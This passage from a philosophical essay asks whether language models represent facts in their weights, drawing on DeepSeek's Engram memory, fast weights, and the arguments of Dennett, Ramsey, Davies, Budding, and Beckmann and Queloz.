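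Far fewer entries contribute to each output here than in an ordinary feed-forward layer, which can also be read as a key-value memory. This makes it easier to tell which entries an answer depends on. Training still determines what each entry contains, so an entry may serve several facts, and a fact may need several entries. The address also depends on the model's activations, so finding the tower's entries requires running the model and seeing which keys match.

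### DeepSeek's n-gram memory

Cheng and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek designed Engram, a memory whose addresses come directly from the text. It looks up short sequences of tokens, known as n-grams, in a large table of trained vectors. Their version uses the last two and the last three tokens at each point in the text.

The table can't have a row for every sequence. Engram merges variants such as capitalised and lower-case words, which cuts a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent, but nearly 10 billion pairs are still possible. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn a sequence into a row number. Different sequences sometimes get the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. Two sequences that share a row in one table rarely share rows in the others. The model joins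 the 16 retrieved rows into one vector.

Next, a gate determines how much of this vector to use. The model computes a key k from the retrieved vector and compares it with the current activation h:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h and k are first scaled to a standard size, d is their length, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 4 lets through about 98 per cent of the retrieved content, and a score of −4 about 2 per cent. The gate can suppress a row that doesn't fit the context, for example because the phrase has several meanings.

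To test the design, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each on the same text. Both divided most of their feed-forward weights among "experts", of which each token uses only a few. In one model, an Engram memory of 5.7 billion weights replaced some of the experts.

| Test, with scores in per cent | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
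| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| C3 (reading comprehension) | 60.1 | 63.6 |

The Engram memory improved direct recall of facts only slightly, and reasoning somewhat more. But when the researchers suppressed the memory's output in the trained model, the model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests, compared with 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge, but caution that the model had never been trained to work without it, which could distort the results.

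Another explanation is that the table mostly helps the model recognise names. Cheng and colleagues describe an ordinary model that needs six layers to process "Diana, Princess of Wales", moving from a country to a title and then to a person. Engram could do much of this processing at once, and later layers could then retrieve facts about her from their own weights. In that case, removing the table would ruin factual answers even though the facts were still stored in the later layers. Some other findings fit this explanation. The gate opens at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", but also at the end of "By the way", which states no fact. Activations in the fifth layer of the Engram model most closely resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the other model, as we'd expect if the table spared the Engram model several layers of processing.

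Researchers could investigate this further with Engram, because different landmarks have different rows. They could train a probe to predict a landmark's city from its rows, then test it on landmarks excluded from its training. If the probe succeeded, the rows would contain information about where landmarks are as well as what they are called.

Later models have adopted the idea. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two of its blocks, and *NGM* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar memory. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), a paper on compressing these tables, says that each row "stores a learned representation". This is consistent with Yetman's contrast, because an Engram row enters the network at an early or middle layer, and all the later layers can process it before the network produces an answer.

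The table is also physically separate from the model's other weights. Because the text alone determines which rows the model needs, a computer can keep the table in its main memory and fetch those rows in advance. When Cheng and colleagues did this with a table of 100 billion weights, processing slowed by at most 2.8 per cent. An engineer can find and overwrite the rows for "Eiffel Tower" without running the model. But other phrases may share some of those rows, and the vectors in them mean nothing without the layers trained to use them.

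### Weights that change during use

All these stores normally stay fixed after training, but fast weights change while a network processes an input. For each token, the network can add the outer product of a key and a value to a matrix, which it can query at later tokens. Test-time training does something similar by taking small training steps on the text the model is processing.

Suppose a model with fast weights reads a story in which the Eiffel Tower has moved to Berlin. One common rule changes the matrix W so that the key k retrieves the new value v:

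new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

For a key of length 1, this removes the old value and writes the new one. In the two-fact example, it adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−1.2, −1.6) to the original, the same change a researcher made earlier to edit the tower's location. Here the network makes the edit itself and can discard it when the story ends.

In an ordinary transformer, activations hold the tower's location as given in the story, and weights hold the location learned in training. With fast weights, the same kind of matrix can hold both. If the matrix's response to the tower's key represents a location the network wrote a second ago, it is hard to see why an identical response couldn't represent a location written during training last year. Someone who thinks content depends on a system's history could still treat the two differently, but the difference would lie in how each location got there,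 not in one being in the weights.

Information can also move between weights and activations. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, accepts that standard networks don't explicitly represent their own knowledge. He describes work with Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activation specifies the weights of a second network, and suggests that this pattern represents the contents of those weights more explicitly. They trained a network to turn the pattern for winning a game into one for losing it. After training on some games, it could do the same for others. Once the knowledge was in a pattern of activation, the rest of the system could alter it as well as use it.

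### Addresses matter more than the line between weights and activations

Gallistel says that neural firing carries information from one part of the brain to another, while memory carries it from one time to another. Activations and weights in a language model differ mostly in a similar way, in how long they last and whether the current input can change them. Even these differences depend on the model's design, as fast weights show.

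For facts, it matters more whether each item in a store can be addressed separately, because that determines whether we can say that a particular fact is stored there. Separate addressing is a matter of degree. A plain table gives each fact its own row, Engram spreads a phrase over 16 rows that other phrases may share, and facts in a matrix with overlapping keys interfere with each other. When a network stores related facts as a geometry, changing one may disturb many others.

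An item can have an exact address without representing the fact in question. Every entry in the table of 200 memorised answers about the Eiffel Tower has an address, but the system can't use any entry as a record of where the tower is to answer a new question.

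## Whether facts in weights are tacit dispositions

A table of landmark locations has an entry for the Eiffel Tower, but an ordinary network has nothing so easy to identify. It may have no stored item for the tower, and just tend to produce "Paris" when asked about it, as a glass tends to break when dropped. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. Many people who think weights hold facts only as dispositions still say the network represents those facts "tacitly". Ramsey thinks they are wrong to call this representation.

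### Explicit, implicit and tacit information

In 1983, Dennett distinguished three ways for a system to have information. A system has information explicitly if it contains a physical item that expresses the information, such as a sentence or a formula, and a mechanism that can read the item. A database with the entry "Eiffel Tower: Paris" has the tower's location explicitly. A system has information implicitly if the information follows logically from what the system has explicitly. If the database also has the entry "Paris: France", it implicitly has the information that the tower is in France, even if nobody draws that conclusion. A system has information tacitly if it has the information only through built-in know-how. For example, a pocket calculator may contain no statement of the rule for carrying a digit, but its circuits carry digits correctly.

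Explicit information always depends on some tacit know-how. The database needs a mechanism for finding and reading its entries. Engineers could write instructions for that mechanism, but another mechanism would then have to read them, and eventually one must work without reading instructions. So it is no criticism of weights to say that what they hold is tacit. But the calculator's know-how applies to any numbers, whereas the tower's location is a single arbitrary fact. It is less obvious that a system could have a fact like that through know-how alone.

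O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A Connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, apply distinctions of this kind to neural networks. They propose that conscious experience consists of the explicit representation of information in networks of neurons. They count stable patterns of activation as explicit, and information in the connection weights as only tacit or potentially explicit, which means that the network can turn it into a pattern of activation. One can accept this classification without accepting their theory of consciousness. It implies that the tower's location is explicit in a language model only when a question leads the model to produce the vector for Paris.

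Calling a fact potentially explicit leaves open what is in the network before it produces the fact. A whistle can produce a note without containing one, but we are more inclined to say that a music box already contains its tune, in the arrangement of pins on the cylinder. To decide which of these the weights resemble, we need to know how they are organised as well as what they can produce.

### Ramsey's argument

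In *Tacit representation and its problems*, Ramsey (2007) discusses a family of notions that assume a close link between a system's dispositions and the information it represents "inexplicitly". He notes that these notions became much more important with the rise of connectionism, but he thinks scientists should abandon them, along with the receptor notion.

His argument begins with the claim that people call a network's architecture representational because it produces the right outputs. A person would need to know where the Eiffel Tower is to answer a question about its location correctly, so people assume that a network that answers correctly must represent the location somewhere in its structure.

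This fairly describes how many people talk, but some now have better reasons than correct outputs alone, such as the editing experiments. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, defends tacit representations on the different ground that any intelligent system must obtain and use information about its surroundings, and that whatever conveys information is a representation of some sort.

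Spitzer discusses the female cricket, which finds a mate by turning towards a male's song and walking to its source. The cricket's hearing tube is specially suited to the song of its own species, and each burst of song triggers one turn and a short walk. Although the task seems to require a map of the surroundings and a route through them, the philosopher Andy Clark concludes that the cricket manages without anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer thinks researchers should understand such skilled behaviour in terms of tacit representations rather than do without representations.

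Her reason is far too broad, because on the same reasoning the firing pin and even the air between two crickets would also be representations.

Ramsey next argues that every mechanism has dispositions. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, and a lock opens for only one key. If a disposition to respond correctly were enough for representation, the lock would represent its key.

This premise is hard to deny, so a defender of tacit representation has to explain which dispositions count. Being learned isn't enough, because an old shoe has also been shaped by its history and doesn't represent the foot it fits. Nor is it enough for the outputs to mean something, as the word "Paris" does and the opening of a lock does not. A jukebox may play the same song, with words, every time someone presses B7, but the wiring behind the button only makes the machine play the song and doesn't state which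 song B7 plays, which is stated on the card beside the button.

Ramsey concludes that people who call dispositions representations confuse know-how with standing for something. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, whom Spitzer also discusses, drew a similar line between skill and representation. Someone choosing a present for a dinner party may consider flowers, but doesn't consider 20 cans of tuna. The brothers thought that this sort of common sense consists of skills rather than facts, that computers can't represent it, and that computers would therefore never be intelligent. Ramsey, by contrast, writes in his preface that most of the theories he criticises might still work once the confusions about representation are gone. A network could therefore be an excellent model of memory, or an excellent source of facts about Paris, without representing any facts.

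However, his premises show only that having a disposition isn't enough for representing something. They leave open whether a disposition depends on a representation, and two systems with the same dispositions can differ in how they are organised inside. Two cooks may both reliably make a good soufflé, one by remembering a written recipe and the other by feel. Both have know-how, but only the first has it because of something that states what to do. Likewise, a model's disposition to answer "Paris" might or might not depend on something in its weights that represents where the tower is.

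### Conforming to a rule and knowing it

The philosopher Martin Davies based an account of tacit knowledge on this difference in 1990. Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* applies his account to language models. Both write about knowledge of rules, but a rule can be as narrow as "answer 'Paris' to questions about the Eiffel Tower's location", so the account also covers single facts.

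Conforming to a rule is the least a system can do, since it requires only that the system's outputs match the rule. Suppose a network correctly labels pictures of cats and dogs. It conforms to a rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog. If the animals' eyes differ just as reliably, it also conforms to a rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Budding points out that an unusual picture, such as a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, could show which rule fits better. But this would only improve our description of what the network does, without explaining why it does it.

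At the other extreme, a system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it contains a statement of the rule and consults it, as a database does. Tacit knowledge is between the two. The system contains no statement of the rule, but something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour the rule describes.

W. V. Quine had raised a difficulty for the idea of a rule that guides someone who can't state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained people's speech by their tacit knowledge of grammar. Quine replied that many different sets of rules fit the same speech, and asked what could make one of them the set that actually guides the speaker. Davies's account provides an answer, because two sets of rules that fit the same behaviour can imply different causes inside the system. It requires three things:

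1. Semantic description. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Questions about landmarks and the names of cities do.
2. Causal systematicity. Transitions from input to output that follow the same pattern of meaning must have a common cause. Davies looks for "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor". All questions about where the Eiffel Tower is, for example, should get their answers through the same mechanism.
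3. Syntactic structure. Inputs that are alike in meaning must share some physical property that engages the common cause. Davies uses "syntactic" for the physical properties of an input that determine its effects, not for grammar.

The most important requirement is causal systematicity. Suppose two networks each correctly answer three questions about the Eiffel Tower and three about the Brandenburg Gate. One uses a single link for all three answers about each landmark, and the other has memorised the six answers separately.

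| | One common cause per landmark | One cause per question |
|---|---|---|
| Links inside the network | 2 | 6 |
| Correct answers to the six questions | 6 | 6 |
| Answers that change if someone redirects one of the tower's links to Berlin | 3 | 1 |
| Answer to a new question about the tower's location | "Paris", if the question engages the tower's link | None stored |

Before anyone intervenes, the two networks give the same answers to the six questions and both conform to the rule, but only the network with common causes has tacit knowledge of where the landmarks are. This distinction resembles the one between a table of locations and a table of answers, though neither network needs to contain a table. Attributing tacit knowledge to a system can therefore involve more than attributing a disposition to it, because it also implies what will happen if someone damages or changes part of the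 mechanism.

Common causes can also be too broad. Every answer of "Paris" uses the model's output for that word, whether the question is about the Eiffel Tower or the Louvre. If someone changed that output to "Berlin", the model would give Berlin as the location of every landmark in Paris. Budding therefore expects a common cause to take part in all transitions of its own type and in no others. A common cause for the tower's location would have to help answer many wordings of the question about the tower, but not questions about the Louvre.

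### Davies's objection to neural networks

Davies himself denied that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they lacked the required syntactic structure. He relied on a point Paul Smolensky had made in 1988. In a distributed network, the pattern of activation for coffee in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", whereas a conventional computer uses the same symbol for coffee wherever it occurs. If inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism will process them all.

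Budding replies that the requirement is too strict. She argues that it is enough for a model to place inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space, because nearby vectors tend to engage the same mechanism. She credits this closeness to a language model's embedding layer, which gives similar words similar vectors.

In the two-fact matrix, a key only has to be near the tower's to produce the answer "Paris". Suppose one wording of the question produces the key (0.8, 0.6) instead of the tower's (0.6, 0.8). The matrix returns (1.24, 0.68), which has a dot product of 1.92 with the vector for Paris and 0.56 with the vector for Berlin, so the model still answers "Paris". It would do so for any key less than 45 degrees from the tower's. These keys share the property of lying within that range, even though they aren't identical, so Budding's weaker requirement seems to preserve the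 purpose of Davies's. In a large model, with far more facts and many overlapping keys, the range for each fact would be much narrower and less regular, and the keys for some wordings might fall outside it.

The embedding layer probably can't provide this nearness by itself, though. In a transformer, that layer uses the same row of weights for "coffee" in both phrases, apart from any information it adds about the word's position, so even Davies's strict requirement seems to hold there for a repeated word. But facts seem to be retrieved in later layers, where the vectors for "coffee" differ because attention has mixed in the context. The embedding layer also can't recognise that "the tower built for the 1889 World's Fair" means the Eiffel Tower, because it processes each token separately. The layers between embedding and retrieval would have to bring the two phrases close together.

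### Editing as evidence of common causes

Budding's evidence that real models are causally systematic comes from the editing experiments of Meng and colleagues. If an edit changes a common cause, the answers to rephrased questions should change too, and the answers to unrelated questions should not. The experiments found roughly this pattern. She concludes that the feed-forward layers behave as a kind of causal common factor and that there is "compelling", though preliminary, evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models.

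Budding also gives several reasons for caution. The edits were imperfect, perhaps because some missed the common cause or because superposition keeps the causes of different facts from being cleanly separate. She cites Hase and colleagues' criticism and notes that a common cause may extend over several layers. It is also unclear when machine-learning interventions justify conclusions about causes, since they may change more than researchers intend. The experiments also used early models.

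An edit can also override what a model has stored without changing it. If a network had memorised each answer about the tower separately, but produced the same key for all the questions, one new link could override every answer. The edited network's answers would then have a common cause only because a researcher had added one.

The edits more directly support the claim that different wordings produce similar keys, since otherwise one change couldn't affect the answers to all of them. That is evidence for Budding's version of syntactic structure. To test whether the original model's answers had a common cause, researchers could instead look for a small change that removes the model's ability to give the tower's location when asked in one way, and then check whether it has also lost that ability when asked in other ways. If the answers about the tower disappear together while those about other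 landmarks remain, they probably had a common cause in the original model.

Such a test would have to allow for redundancy, because a model might have two paths to the tower's location that each work for every wording. Blocking one path might then have no effect, even though each path is a common cause of the model's answers. If one path worked for some wordings and the other for the rest, the model would be somewhere between knowing the fact tacitly and memorising its answers.

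### Whether a common cause represents anything

Even if a model passes Davies's test for the Eiffel Tower's location, Ramsey can still ask why the common cause should count as a representation. As Budding explains Davies's account, a causal common factor may have a semantic description but doesn't need one. Only the inputs and outputs must have meaning, and in a language model they get it from how people use the words.

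A fire alarm shows why this matters. Suppose an office building has an alarm button on each of ten floors, and every button sends a current through the same relay, which rings a bell. The inputs and the output have meanings, since pressing a button means there is a fire and the bell means people should leave. The relay is the common cause of all ten transitions, and the inputs share a physical property that engages it, the current. So the alarm seems to satisfy all three of Davies's requirements, and disabling the relay would stop all ten buttons from working. But the relay is a clear example of what Ramsey calls a causal mediator.

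A defender of Davies could accept that the alarm tacitly knows that a fire is a reason to leave. The notion of tacit knowledge would then be useful for describing how a system is organised, but it would give us no reason to think that the system contains representations. Budding describes tacit knowledge as implicitly represented rules, but meeting the requirements doesn't show that the rules are represented. She does think the structures that make a model good at predicting language probably reflect something about what the language means, and suggests looking for semantic descriptions of them.

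Finding such a description may not be enough to show that a fact is represented either. An engineer might label a relay "fire", and the label would be accurate and helpful, because the relay passes on a signal only when someone has reported a fire. The label represents fire, but it doesn't make the relay represent fire. Similarly, "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" may be the best short description of what a mechanism in a language model does, even if the mechanism doesn't represent that fact.

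Still, Davies's test answers part of Ramsey's complaint. If a network has one common cause for its outputs about the tower's location and another for those about the gate's, it has separate structures for the two facts, or at least parts of its weights that make separate contributions. The test therefore helps to identify a vehicle, but it leaves open whether anything uses that vehicle as a guide to where the tower is.

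Budding separates two senses of "tacit". Knowledge is tacit in the first sense if an observer has to work hard to interpret it, and in the second if the structures responsible for it have no semantic description even in principle. In the second sense, a rule that researchers eventually decipher was never tacit but explicit all along. The tower's location in the two-fact matrix would also be explicit, because we can describe exactly what the matrix does with the tower's key.

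Dennett's definition gives a different result because it requires a mechanism that reads the stored item, and it is doubtful that anything in a network reads the matrix in this sense. How easily researchers can decipher the weights depends on the researchers and their tools, and doesn't determine whether the weights explicitly represent anything for the network.

### Facts as links between represented things

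Perhaps the weights connect representations of things rather than containing representations of facts. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz hold a view like this, on which language models form features (directions in activation space that work somewhat like concepts) and learn facts by connecting one feature to another.

Beckmann and Queloz take their main example of a feature from Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found a direction in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became strongly active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to text in different languages, to pictures, and to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF". When the researchers amplified it, the model turned every conversation to the bridge. When asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's, it named the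 bridge. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still debate the reliability of the method for finding such features. But if anything in a language model represents the bridge, this pattern of activation is a good candidate.

A fact about the bridge is then a connection from the bridge's feature to another feature. In the simplest case, one neuron stands for the bridge, another stands for being in San Francisco, and a single large weight connects them. Real features rarely line up with single neurons, so a matrix has to turn the bridge's direction into a mixture of other directions. Beckmann and Queloz imagine a mixture that adds together the directions for San Francisco (times 0.9), completion in 1937 (times 1.0) and the designer Joseph Strauss (times 0.8). They compare the layer to a switchboard that connects thousands of features.

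On this view, the weights contain no third item, alongside the bridge and the city, that represents how the two are related. The weights are like a railway track between two towns, which carries passengers from one to the other but doesn't represent the connection as a line on a map does. This would explain why it is so hard to find something in the network that reads the weights, since the network could get from the bridge to the city without anything reading them.

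Beckmann and Queloz's use of the term "superposition" fits this picture. They speak of representational superposition when the same activations represent several features. For weights, they speak of computational superposition, which means that one component performs several operations at once. If they are right to separate the two, the two-fact matrix performs two operations rather than containing two blended representations. One operation leads from the tower to Paris, and the other leads from the gate to Berlin.

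But a link may not be so different from a statement. The database entry "Eiffel Tower: Paris" also consists of two names and a relation between them, and it states where the tower is by putting the names on the same line. If a relation between two names can state a fact, a relation between two features might do so too. However, a program can take the whole entry as input, compare it with another entry and report that they conflict. A network uses a link by going from one feature to the other, and ordinarily no other part of the network receives the link itself as input.

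Links also don't show what kind of connection they hold. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish connections that belong to a concept's meaning, such as the one between cats and mammals, from connections that depend on how the world happens to be, such as the one between Marie Curie and physics. They think feed-forward layers recall both in the same way. So a link that takes a model from the Eiffel Tower to Paris doesn't show whether the tower's location is a fact about the world or part of what "Eiffel Tower" means. A person could treat the connection either way, and their reaction to news that the tower had been moved would show which. In a model, we would have to look for that difference in how the rest of the network processes such news.

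The link view still relies on dispositions. Beckmann and Queloz say that even the features are encoded in weights, which "dispose" parts of the model to become active in response to certain inputs. When the model isn't running, it has no active representation of the tower or of Paris. It is disposed to form a representation of the tower when the tower's name comes up, and then to form one of Paris. The link view is therefore a more detailed version of the tacit view, in which the weights hold a fact by connecting two representations that exist only while the model is running.

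### Whether tacit states are too limited to be beliefs

A different worry is that tacit states can be used for too few purposes to count as knowledge or belief. Stich argued in the 1970s that states such as those behind our grasp of grammar differ from beliefs because they are largely cut off from the rest of our reasoning. Budding mentions a similar point, citing Gareth Evans and Davies. People use their tacit knowledge of grammar mostly to form and understand sentences, but they can use a belief in many more situations. For example, someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can use this to book a train, win a bet, correct a child or mislead a tourist. People who tacitly know a rule about word order would have to work out what the rule is before they could use it to win a bet about word order.

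Budding adds that people are often unaware of what they know tacitly, and may lack the concepts to state it. Most speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't describe because they don't have a linguist's vocabulary. Knowing what the capital of France is, by contrast, requires some concept of France and of a capital. Budding sets these issues aside and keeps the term "tacit knowledge" mainly because others already use it.

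The comparison with grammar may understate what a language model can do with a fact. A model can use the Eiffel Tower's location for many purposes, and can combine it with information it has only just received. If a user writes that their hotel is in the same city as the tower and asks which currency to bring, the model can answer that they need euros. A rule of grammar isn't available for such varied purposes. If features work like concepts, as Beckmann and Queloz suggest, the model may also have something like the concepts that the fact involves. However, models often retrieve a fact in one direction only, a narrower use than we'd expect of a belief.

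The varied uses also depend mainly on activations. Once the model has retrieved the vector for Paris, later layers can combine it with almost anything. The stored link only produces that vector when its key is present. The model can't search its weights for everything it has stored about Paris, or check one stored link against another without first retrieving what they lead to. So even if the retrieved fact is as widely available as a belief, the weights that produced it can only be used to retrieve it.

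This limitation matters less than it may seem, because human memories are rather similar. Someone who has known for years where the Eiffel Tower is usually can't compare that belief with another until at least one of them comes to mind. If a stored state had to take part in reasoning directly to count as a belief, much of what people believe while thinking about something else wouldn't count.

Whether the model has beliefs also depends on what a belief is. Some philosophers think that to believe something is just to have a wide enough range of suitable dispositions, such as dispositions to answer correctly, plan accordingly and be surprised by contrary evidence. If so, a model with enough of these dispositions could believe that the tower is in Paris even if nothing in its weights represented the tower's location. Representing a fact is also not enough for believing it, since a printed guidebook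 represents the tower's location but has no beliefs.
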